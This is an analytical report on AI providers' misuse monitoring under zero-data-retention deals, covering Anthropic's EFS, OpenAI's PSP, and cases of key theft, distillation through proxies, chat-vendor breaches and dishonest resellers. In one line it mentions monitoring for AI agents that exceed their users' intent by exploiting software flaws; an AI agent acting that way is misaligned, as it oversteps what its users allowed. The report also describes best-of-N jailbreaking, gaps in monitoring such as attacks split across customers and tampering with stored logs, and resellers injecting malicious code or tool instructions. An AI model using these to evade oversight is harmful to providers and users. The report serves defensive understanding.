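This sort of analysis would quickly show that the plugin vendor's account serves online shops, because most messages would fall into groups about late parcels, returns and skin creams. It might also detect the script that uses the skin-care shop's assistant as a free programming tool. Counting requests on a shared account would miss the script, but hardly anyone else on the account asks about Python, so the script's messages could form their own group and stand out clearly.

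The visitor with the virus would probably go unnoticed. Five conversations are too few to form a group, and the minimum group size that protects ordinary people's privacy would hide them anyway. An analyst who spotted the programming group also couldn't tell which shop it came from unless the vendor had labelled the requests. Grouping by subject therefore shows what an account is used for and finds large-scale misuse, but it cannot replace an identifying code for each visitor.

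### What the provider still does not know

By default, the provider can hold the full text of a conversation for a month or more and still lack most of its context. It may not know which website the conversation came from, because the system prompt can omit the site's name, and nobody checks the name when one is given.

The provider also knows little about the audience. An identical request about a strong acne treatment could come from a pharmacist's website or from a shop popular with 13-year-olds. Anthropic's profiles have a field for the customer's country but no standard field for age, though a platform that knew the customer's age could include it in the free-form notes.

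It is hardest for a provider to see what happens to an answer after it is sent. OpenAI's logs can show that its model produced a reply, but not whether the plugin displayed it unchanged, whether a shop employee corrected it, or what the visitor did next. If the assistant wrongly told the customer that the eczema cream was safe to use around the eyes, OpenAI might keep that sentence for 30 days without learning whether anyone had followed it.

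## Monitoring across many requests when the provider may not keep the text

Some misuse doesn't show in any single request. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example, published in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. A person asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. A student or a system administrator might ask either question, but together the questions may be preparation for an attack. To connect them, someone has to keep the first conversation until the second arrives. But model providers promise businesses with zero data retention (ZDR) not to keep their conversations, and many of those businesses have made similar promises to their own customers.

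In 2026 this conflict led to a public dispute over how long Anthropic and OpenAI could keep business customers' text. Both companies arrived at much the same idea of letting the customer hold the text while the provider's software searches it.

### Why a filter needs a memory

Anthropic's main example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If a filter stops 99.5% of such attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 500 gets through is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record of it cannot link the 500 attempts to one another.

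The provider could sometimes catch this without the text. Several hundred blocked requests from one account would stand out in the classifier results that Anthropic keeps even for ZDR customers. Houze's example is harder to catch because a classifier would probably score both questions as harmless. Only a system that can go back to the words, or to a summary of them, could connect the two. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, similarly argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article, that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

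Detecting stolen credentials is another reason to keep text. The only sign of a stolen API key may be a change in how the account is used, which the provider can notice only if it has a record of earlier use.

### From a 30-day rule to a public beta

Anthropic acted first, and on June 9, 2026 it began keeping all prompts and replies for its most capable models for at least 30 days, even for customers who had ZDR. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models whose abilities go substantially beyond those of earlier generations and make misuse riskier. The first two were Claude Fable 5, which is generally available, and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved partners. They share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly against hacking and biological misuse. Anthropic added version 5.1 of both models on August 31 and version 5.2 on November 9.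 The existing terms still apply to its other models.

Customers could not avoid the rule by using a cloud reseller, because it also applied on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. In Anthropic's own console, they could limit its reach by turning retention on for one workspace and keeping ZDR in the rest. Microsoft customers needed a separate subscription for the new models to do the same. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains the rule and offers customers a white paper on the threats and the privacy controls.

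Many businesses objected, partly for practical reasons. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes what the company heard from more than 100 of them. A business that lets another outside company hold its data has to notify its own customers and update its contracts. Some also work under strict rules about who may see certain material, such as legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports, and want their own staff to do any human review.

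According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on it because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the rule would be unpopular and could damage its business if competitors did not adopt it too. It still considered the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

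OpenAI did not adopt a similar rule, and on August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), describing it as a way to look for patterns across requests while still offering ZDR. The next day, Bloomberg first reported that Anthropic planned to relax its rule. Anthropic confirmed this on September 1 by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), and gave eligible customers temporary ZDR on the Fable models in the meantime. Kovacs's *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026) reported that EFS was in public beta, a release for wider testing, by November 24.

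The press differed on how far Anthropic had retreated. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described the company as backing away from the requirement, while Bonifacic (2026) wrote *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. "Softens" is more accurate because Anthropic still keeps the text for 30 days by default. The policy changed where EFS customers may store their data, but The Stack noted that they must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

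### How Anthropic's system works

EFS separates the storage of conversations from the software that checks them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes the beta version. For a business that buys Claude directly from Anthropic and turns on every option, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The business sets up storage in its own cloud account. It chooses the encryption keys, decides who has access and keeps a log of who opened what.
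2. Its software sends prompts to Claude as before, and Anthropic's existing filters check each request separately.
3. The prompt and the reply go into the business's storage. After the transfer, Anthropic keeps no copy.
4. Automated software analyses a moving window of the stored traffic. It looks for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the business's credentials.
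5. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, an alert that contains neither prompts nor replies. The business's security team can collect it from the storage or through an API, and can feed it into the system it uses for other security alerts.
6. The team looks up the conversations in its own storage and decides what to do.

The software also looks for AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database.

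Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Shops therefore can't tell who holds their visitors' messages just because a plugin vendor says it "uses EFS". Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the customer's cloud company bills for storing, reading and moving the data.

Some details depend on the reseller. For customers using Bedrock or the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in that company's environment. Microsoft's customers did not yet have EFS when the beta opened.

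Accounts also differ on how long an EFS customer must keep the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reported in September that the 30-day requirement would remain, but The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. Anthropic's announcement mentions only a "rolling window". The length matters because deleting the text after a day would hide any attack that took a week.

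### OpenAI's three arrangements

OpenAI's developer documentation now describes three arrangements with similar names. They differ in who holds the text and whether OpenAI's staff can read it.

Under Zero Data Retention (ZDR) with Private Safety Processing, the customer provides the storage and must meet extra technical requirements, which OpenAI lists in a separate guide. OpenAI's automated systems check related requests together. If the systems find a risk, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff do not receive the text. To appeal, the customer can investigate the alert in its own records and choose which conversations to share with OpenAI.

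Under Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly "Eyes Off", OpenAI stores the text in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. Its staff are not allowed to review the text unless the law requires it. In its notes on a newer interface called Decisions, OpenAI says it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review under this policy, which suggests that it may not keep everything.

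Safety Retention gives OpenAI the most access. OpenAI can apply it to specific customers if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI may then keep the text that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read that text.

A customer might not get to choose among the three. OpenAI reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw a customer's ZDR for particular models and keep the text under Private Retention or Safety Retention instead. In August OpenAI said it had designed PSP so that it could continue to offer ZDR, but its right to withdraw ZDR makes that offer less firm. A plugin vendor that had promised shops "our AI provider never stores your chats" might have to retract the promise after such a notice.

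The last two arrangements also cover fewer of OpenAI's services than ZDR does. They apply to the company's main text interfaces but not to its real-time interface, which a plugin might use for voice chat.

The table compares these arrangements with Anthropic's, for customers who buy directly from the model provider.

| Arrangement | Stores the text | Holds the keys | Runs the detector | Receives the alert | May read the text |
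|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Covered Models | Anthropic | Anthropic; eligible customers can add their own | Anthropic | Anthropic | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers, for example after a flag |
| EFS with every option on | Customer | Customer | Anthropic | Customer | Customer's staff |
| OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | Customer | Customer | OpenAI | Customer, in full; OpenAI, category and severity only | Customer's staff |
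| OpenAI's Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI | Customer, in the design previewed in August | OpenAI | As above, in the August design | No OpenAI staff, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI | Not specified | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff, if a classifier flags the text |

OpenAI's exception for images that may show child sexual abuse also applies under Private Retention.

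Commenting in August, Gogia thought Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the evidence and the provider to keep only the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has moved most of the way to OpenAI's position. It may have gone further, since it says flags go directly to customers and does not say whether it receives a copy.

### How software can read what staff cannot

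Both companies say that their employees cannot read the text a customer stores under these systems. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that a program the company wrote still has to decrypt the text to scan it, wherever the customer keeps it. Encryption protects a conversation in storage, but once the program decrypts it, the words are in a computer's memory in readable form, and whoever controls the computer or the program could in principle copy them.

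A partial remedy is the trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that hides its contents even from the people who run the machine. It usually comes with remote attestation, which lets an outsider check which program is running inside. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it. The customer's key service releases the decryption key only if this fingerprint matches that of the version the customer approved. If an employee secretly altered the detector to copy out conversations, the fingerprint would change and the altered program would not get the key.

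In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, Private Stack, argues for this kind of technology because encryption, protected processors and attestation can give stronger guarantees than a policy alone. The talk also covers problems with such systems, including appeals, security incidents and software updates. Each update gives the detector a new fingerprint, which someone at the customer has to approve. If approval takes a month, the customer runs a month-old detector against new attacks, but if approval is automatic, the check gives the customer very little protection.

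A matching fingerprint also proves only that the program is the expected one. Somebody outside the company has to inspect the program to find out whether it behaves well. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on private AI services, describes Google's Private AI Compute as difficult to verify because outsiders have neither the source code nor the finished program. It also finds that Anthropic's white paper on its protected-processor design offers only a high-level overview. These criticisms predate EFS and PSP, but both need the same outside inspection.

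It is unclear where Anthropic's detector runs when a customer buys directly from the company. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote on X that the monitoring is "done via automated systems we provide to you". This could mean that the detector runs in the customer's own cloud account, or that Anthropic runs it and reads the storage remotely. The first design would require much less trust in Anthropic, because the customer could watch what the detector sends out.

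Limiting what the alert can contain is a simpler protection. Suppose OpenAI's signal consists of one of ten categories and one of three severity levels. Its 30 possible values hold less than five bits of information, far too little to carry a sentence about eczema. But this works only if nothing else gets out. Error reports and debugging tools often copy the text a program was processing when it failed, so a customer would want to know whether this happens when the detector fails.

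### Detection rates and audits

Neither company's announcement gives the share of attacks its system finds or the number of false alarms it raises, and a business choosing between these systems would want to know both.

The companies could measure how much safety the stored text provides. They could plant known attacks in test traffic, split each one across several sessions, and compare how many the detector finds with the stored text to how many it finds when it can check only one request at a time. No such measurement appears in the dispute, although Anthropic asked customers to give up ZDR for this safety benefit. Some attacks are visible only across requests, but that does not establish how many of them the detectors catch.

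By early September, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed its specific criteria for treating a pattern as an attack, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. Secrecy is defensible because attackers would study any published criteria, but it means customers who do legitimate security work can't tell in advance what will set off an alert.

The same article found that neither company had published an independent audit of its design. OpenAI has a recent SOC 2 report, a standard outside audit of a company's controls in areas such as security and privacy. OpenAI says the report covers July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026, a period that ended seven weeks before the company previewed PSP.

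The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that OpenAI had not yet published the technical details. OpenAI promised a white paper for September, and its documentation now refers customers to one. A white paper can let experts look for flaws in the design, but customers would still need attestation or an audit to learn whether the system in use matches it.

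On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. PSP is a monitoring system, so it would be an obvious candidate for testing if OpenAI gives them access.

### When customers review alerts about themselves

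EFS sends alerts to people at the business whose traffic caused them. Anthropic reasons that large businesses already watch for misuse by their own employees, and that their reviewers have the training and clearance to see sensitive material. Banks strongly influenced the design. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, eight members of a group that includes the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and other large US banks spent months working with Anthropic on questions such as who would hold the data and the keys. Wells Fargo said in the announcement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

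Anthropic sends the flags to the customer's own people, which makes good sense for a bank. If a thief is using an employee's password, the bank wants to know at once and can find out who was at the keyboard faster than Anthropic can. But the bank also has to find staff to investigate the flags. Gogia says that ZDR moves the burden of investigating to the customer.

The arrangement is much weaker when the customer is the attacker or earns money from one. A criminal business that receives a Safety Case learns that its method is detectable and can change it. The two companies protect against this differently. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert, so it can act against an account even if the customer ignores every warning. But it would be acting without the evidence, and to clear its name, an honest customer might have to hand over the conversations that ZDR was supposed to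 protect.

Anthropic says its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic from customers with temporary zero data retention (ZDR). These measures would stop an attacker whose individual requests look dangerous. They are weakest against attacks spread across many requests, which are the reason Anthropic began storing text.

A dishonest customer might also delete or alter conversations before the detector reads them. The provider could guard against this fairly easily. To catch deletions, it could compare the number of requests, which it already counts for billing, with the number of conversations in the customer's storage. To catch alterations, it could keep a short code computed from each conversation. Neither announcement mentions such checks.

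The most serious gap in monitoring may be in detecting attacks that span several customers. Both companies say they worry about attacks that involve several accounts. If all the accounts belong to one bank, the bank's storage holds the whole attack, but if the attacker uses accounts at three businesses, each business stores only part of it. OpenAI could notice that three customers had set off the same category of alert in the same week, but only if each part looked suspicious by itself. Neither company explains in its announcement whether a detector can compare text from different customers, and customers who insisted on keeping their text to themselves might not agree to that.

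### What this means for a website's chat box

The dispute does not directly affect most embedded assistants. The 30-day rule covers only Anthropic's most capable models, and a shop does not need such a model to answer questions about parcels.

Suppose, though, that the skin-care shop's plugin vendor starts to offer Claude Fable 5.2 as a premium option. By default, Anthropic would keep the message about order 4417 and the eczema for 30 days. The vendor might not qualify for Anthropic's temporary ZDR, which covers customers' "own internal business applications", a phrase Anthropic does not define. A public chat box on another company's website does not seem to fit that description, although a tool that helps the vendor's staff sort complaints would.

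According to Anthropic, certain products built on Claude may also extend the ZDR option to their own eligible business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. A chat plugin could be such a product if its vendor had an agreement and the shop using it were eligible. Anthropic doesn't say how large or how closely regulated a business must be to qualify. The companies that praised EFS in its announcement include Stripe, Snowflake and Cognition, all much bigger than the typical chatbot vendor.

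If the vendor did get EFS, it would, as the customer, hold the text in its own cloud account. With 1,000 shops and 200 conversations a day at each, a 30-day window contains six million conversations. At 20 kilobytes each, that is about 120 gigabytes, which is cheap to store but would be valuable to a thief. The shopper with eczema has gained privacy from Anthropic, a large company with a documented security programme, but now depends on the chatbot vendor's security. The change is smaller if the vendor was already keeping the conversations for its dashboard. In either case, "zero data retention" describes only what the model provider keeps.

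The alerts would also go to the vendor. For misuse by a visitor, this may be an improvement. If a visitor has five conversations about a computer virus on one of the vendor's 1,000 sites, a detector that can compare requests should be able to notice them, provided the vendor sends an end-user identifier or the conversations closely resemble one another. The vendor can then look up the shop and the visitor. But a vendor with six employees may have nobody to read such alerts, whereas a bank has a security team. The vendor also has a reason to be lenient with a shop that pays its subscription on time.

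EFS passes the duty to monitor down the chain because large customers asked to do the reviewing themselves. Theory predicted that contracts would shift this duty, but because providers fear liability. A small vendor that adopts the same system takes on review work designed for a large customer such as a bank.

A shop with its own API key is even less likely to benefit. It would need a cloud storage account, somebody to manage the encryption keys, and the provider's approval, which can be slow even for a business ready to spend money. In *Zero Data Retention (ZDR) request*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, Shane described submitting a form on May 23, 2026 and having no acknowledgement after four business days, although Shane's company was ready to sign an annual commitment. This is only one developer's experience, but the skin-care shop could not offer such a commitment.

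## Reported cases of misuse and data theft through intermediaries

Companies and researchers have reported two main kinds of incident in the chains of companies that supply rented AI. In one, someone uses a model through stolen accounts or accounts that hide the user's identity. In the other, an intermediary loses data it held for others. Public records of six cases from 2024 to 2026 show roughly which company failed, who noticed and who told whom, though most of the information comes from the companies involved.

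### Stolen keys to Microsoft's AI service

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' API keys to produce illicit content on Azure OpenAI, its service that sells access to OpenAI's models. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. In December, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia.

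Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes how the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, divided the work. Creators wrote tools to bypass the service's safeguards. Providers adapted and resold them, often at several price levels, for use with accounts that other people paid for. Users then made content with the tools, much of it sexual images of celebrities.

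The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. When the filings became public in January 2025, members began to blame one another, and some apparently wrote to Microsoft's lawyers accusing others. One email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users, though the sender may have had a grudge and nobody has confirmed the number. Microsoft later named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals. It says the first filing helped it learn how the group worked.

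About five months passed between the discovery and the lawsuit. Microsoft does not say how long the thieves had been using the keys before July, and its announcement does not mention whether it warned the customers who owned them. A customer in the skin-care shop's position might have learned of the theft from a bill. Demir and colleagues' later survey of public websites showed that such keys are still available.

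### Claude's answers as training material for competitors

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude's answers to build a competitor. Anthropic also does not sell access to Claude in China.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of getting around both rules. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

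According to Anthropic, the developers bought access from commercial proxy services, which resell Claude and other models through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

The 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each. A shop whose assistant answers 200 messages a day would exceed that in four days, so the volume per account would have revealed little. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by comparing accounts. Many sent variations of the same prompt, aimed at the same narrow skills, and some shared payment methods and timing. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless on its own but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive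 from hundreds of accounts.

Anthropic then used network addresses, request metadata and information from other companies to work out who was behind the accounts. It says the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic therefore identified companies that had used a reseller, which is a better result than the theory of the accountability horizon would suggest. But these campaigns involved many thousands of accounts and gave Anthropic strong commercial reasons to investigate, whereas a stranger who misuses one shop's chat box leaves far fewer clues.

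Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't say how long the other two campaigns ran before it noticed them. It has since built new detection tools, tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, and begun sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

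Anthropic has not published the evidence behind its attribution, so outsiders cannot check the accusation from the announcement. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and uses the case to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported, though neither fact makes the accusation false.

### The US advisory and China's reply

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made a broader accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic accused. The agencies say that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting in late 2024 or earlier, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

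Much of the advisory concerns intermediaries. The accused companies allegedly spread their requests across the developers' own APIs, cloud resellers and request routers, which the agencies call aggregators. The agencies say that some aggregators automatically hide information about the user. They also describe a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that hides where requests come from. If one route closed, software switched to another. No single company would have seen the whole campaign, so the agencies want model providers, cloud companies and aggregators to compare what they see.

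Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek extracted data from GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and months after R1 came out. DeepSeek released later versions of V3, which could explain part of the list if the dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, so Moonshot did not need a proxy to use it. These problems cast more doubt on the lists of models than on the general accusation, which agrees with Anthropic's account.

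China's foreign ministry rejected the claims the next day. It urged the US to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, Associated Press). The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. It also called distillation a common and neutral technique that US companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times).

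Anthropic and the US agencies agree that distillation itself is legitimate. They object to false accounts and resale into a country where the models are not for sale, so defending the technique doesn't address their complaint. The ministry's denial does address it, but the ministry offers no evidence, and outsiders have little more than each side's statements to rely on.

The agencies advise providers to watch for unusually heavy use and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, but these defences could also affect ordinary chat boxes. A plugin vendor with 1,000 shops sends many similar requests, because most shops keep the vendor's template prompt. A provider might still suspect the vendor after seeing that the requests concern customer service, since customer-service dialogue is among the skills that Alibaba allegedly wanted to copy. If the suspicion were wrong, visitors to all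 1,000 shops could receive worse answers, and neither the vendor nor the shops would know why.

### The theft of Drift's access tokens

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is a chat agent that businesses put on their websites. Many businesses had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, using OAuth tokens, which let one service read another's data without a password. Whoever stole Drift's tokens could read those records too.

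Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired to investigate, dated the start of the intrusion to March 22, 2025, according to findings published in Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The intruder entered Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub, later reached Drift's cloud systems, and took the tokens. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain that from August 8 to at least August 18, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce customers and then searched it for passwords and keys.

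The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) used Drift as a way for visitors to its website to get in touch. It published an unusually detailed account:

- **August 12:** The intruder logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce records with a stolen credential and spent the next two days studying how they were organised.
- **August 17:** The intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then tried to delete the trace of the export.
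- **August 20:** Salesloft cut Drift's connections to Salesforce for all customers and posted a notice. Cloudflare did not yet know that this concerned its own data.
- **August 23:** Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare.
- **September 2:** Cloudflare told the affected customers.

Those customers therefore waited 16 days after the theft, six before Cloudflare knew about it and ten while it investigated. The delay mattered because some customers had pasted passwords or keys into support messages. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them, though it saw no sign that anyone had used them.

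Companies passed news of the breach along the supply chain one at a time, and sometimes an affected company was not told. The software company Elastic received no notice that the breach had affected it, but it checked anyway and found one exposed email account. The security company Sophos (2025) also had to ask its own suppliers whether they had lost data through Drift. As of its September 3 advisory, one of the three had not yet answered.

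Salesloft initially indicated that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were safe. Google corrected this on August 28, reporting that the thief had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read email in a very small number of accounts on August 9. Google then advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the service as potentially stolen.

Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5, which removed the chat box from its customers' websites for 11 days. Salesloft also replaced credentials, improved its logs and limited staff access. Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce records and began replacing the secrets for these connections weekly. Salesloft has since added two more subprocessors for Drift, the chatbot company Ada in March 2026 and 1Mind in May.

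The intruder stole the text from customer-service records without needing to attack a language model. The skin-care shop would face a similar risk if its chat vendor held a token for the order system. A thief who took that token could get the addresses and purchases of customers who had never opened the chat. The shop could limit the damage by giving the vendor a token that opens one order at a time.

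### A recruitment chatbot and an analytics company

In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined McHire, a website where people apply for jobs at McDonald's. Applicants talk to Olivia, a chatbot run by the vendor Paradox.ai. The researchers got into an old Paradox.ai test account whose username and password were both "123456". A second flaw let them open other people's applications, including names, contact details and chats. They estimated that the system held 64 million records.

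The researchers told McDonald's and Paradox.ai on June 30, and the companies fixed the flaw within about a day. Paradox.ai said that nobody had used the test account since 2019 and that the researchers were the only outsiders to get in. It also announced a programme to reward people who report flaws. The 64 million figure refers to what a thief could have reached. The company said the researchers saw the details of five applicants.

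Monitoring by McDonald's and its vendor did not reveal the weak password, which may have been usable for years. The public knows about it because two outsiders investigated and published what they found.

OpenAI used a third-party tracker from the analytics company Mixpanel on the website where developers manage their API accounts. On November 9, 2025, Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had exported some of its data. It told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on November 25 it gave OpenAI the affected records. OpenAI informed its customers the following day.

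According to OpenAI's notice, the records could include an account holder's name, email address, approximate location, browser, and account identifiers. They contained no conversations, API requests or keys. The records would not have included visitors to the skin-care shop, but they could have included its owner if the shop had its own OpenAI account. A criminal could use the details in these records to write a convincing fake message from OpenAI asking for the API key. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began a wider review of its suppliers.

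### What the cases have in common

| Case | What failed | Who noticed or acted first | Time taken | Who told whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | Customers' exposed keys | Microsoft | Five months from discovery to lawsuit | Microsoft told a court and later the public |
| Distillation of Claude | Checks on new accounts | Anthropic | Unknown, except that one campaign was still running | Anthropic told other companies, authorities and the public |
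| Distillation of several US models | Checks on accounts at several companies | Unclear | Nearly two years from the first alleged extraction to the advisory | US agencies told the public |
| Drift | Security at the chat vendor | Salesloft and Salesforce | Five months from first intrusion to cutting off the tokens | Vendors told site operators, who told their customers |
| McHire | Security at the chat vendor | Outside researchers | Possibly years, then about a day to fix | Researchers told the vendor and McDonald's |
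| Mixpanel | Security at the tracking company | Mixpanel | 17 days from discovery to customer notice | Mixpanel told OpenAI, which told its customers |

No site operator raised the first alarm in any of the six cases. Model providers noticed misuse of their own services, and suppliers or outsiders revealed the data losses. This fits the theory that a company sees little beyond its immediate partners, but it could also result from how the cases became public. A provider has the staff and often a commercial reason to publish a threat report, while a small shop that finds strangers using its chat box will probably change the key and say nothing.

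The Drift breach gives a rough idea of how many affected organisations don't disclose an impact publicly. Google told The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In early September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had publicly confirmed an impact, about 3% of that number. Some of the 700 may have lost nothing, and others may have told their customers privately. Still, a count of public confirmations at that point would have missed most of the potentially affected organisations, even in a breach this well known.

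These six cases cannot establish a rate of misuse or theft without figures for the number of chat vendors, keys and accounts in use, and an estimate of how many incidents go undetected. They also cannot test the prediction that misuse is discovered sooner on a shop's own key than on a vendor's shared account, because none involves a visitor misusing a shop's assistant. Such misuse does happen, as Kaya and colleagues' study suggests, but it rarely leads to a public report.

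### Unofficial resellers under test

Research on unofficial resellers avoids part of this problem, because the researchers choose the services and test them all. These resellers offer access to well-known models, often at a discount or in countries where the developer does not sell. A reseller has to decrypt each request before passing it on, so it can read and change both the requests and the replies. It also controls which model name the buyer sees on the reply.

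Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services through the code published with research papers. At least 187 papers had used them. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four had shut down before the study ended. The study excluded routers such as OpenRouter that disclose where they send requests.

The researchers then tested eight models at each of three popular services. They sent each model a fixed set of questions and compared the style of its answers with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting. In 11 of the 24 tests, the answers matched a different model from the one being sold. For example, two of the services sold GPT-5 but returned answers that resembled those of a small open model. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions.

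Four of the 11 mismatches do not look like fraud, because the answers matched a larger or newer model from the same family, which a dishonest seller would have little reason to supply. Even a matching fingerprint is weak assurance of quality for a buyer, since the worst drop in quality occurred where the fingerprint matched the advertised model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Changed settings or cut-off answers might explain this, but the study could not establish the cause.

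A newer study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 by asking the same factual questions through the resellers and through the official APIs. Seven of the ten discount services gave noticeably different results from the official API for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the link with price is plausible but unproven.

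When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of the 35 combinations of service and model gained or lost a warning flag. A clean result does not rule out substitution. In simulations where a cheaper relative of GPT-6 Astra wrote a quarter of the answers, the test raised a flag only 4% of the time, compared with 78% when the cheaper model wrote half.

Five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. One let the researchers check the account balance, which showed that it had charged for the extra tokens. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, a shop sending 200 requests a day would pay about $4 to $60 a day for text it had not sent. The reseller might have added hidden instructions to each request or simply inflated the count. In the first case, the shop's assistant would be following instructions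 that neither the shop nor the model provider wrote.

Four services returned instructions to run a tool even though the request had forbidden tools. The researchers did not run the tools, and the problem had disappeared by the second round. At the skin-care shop, software that followed such an instruction might look up or change an order without a good reason. The shop's software should therefore check that a tool is allowed before running it.

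### Altered code and stolen credentials

Some resellers do more than substitute models. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code into replies, and two routers tried to avoid detection by doing harm only under certain conditions. Seventeen used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted in the traffic as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet.

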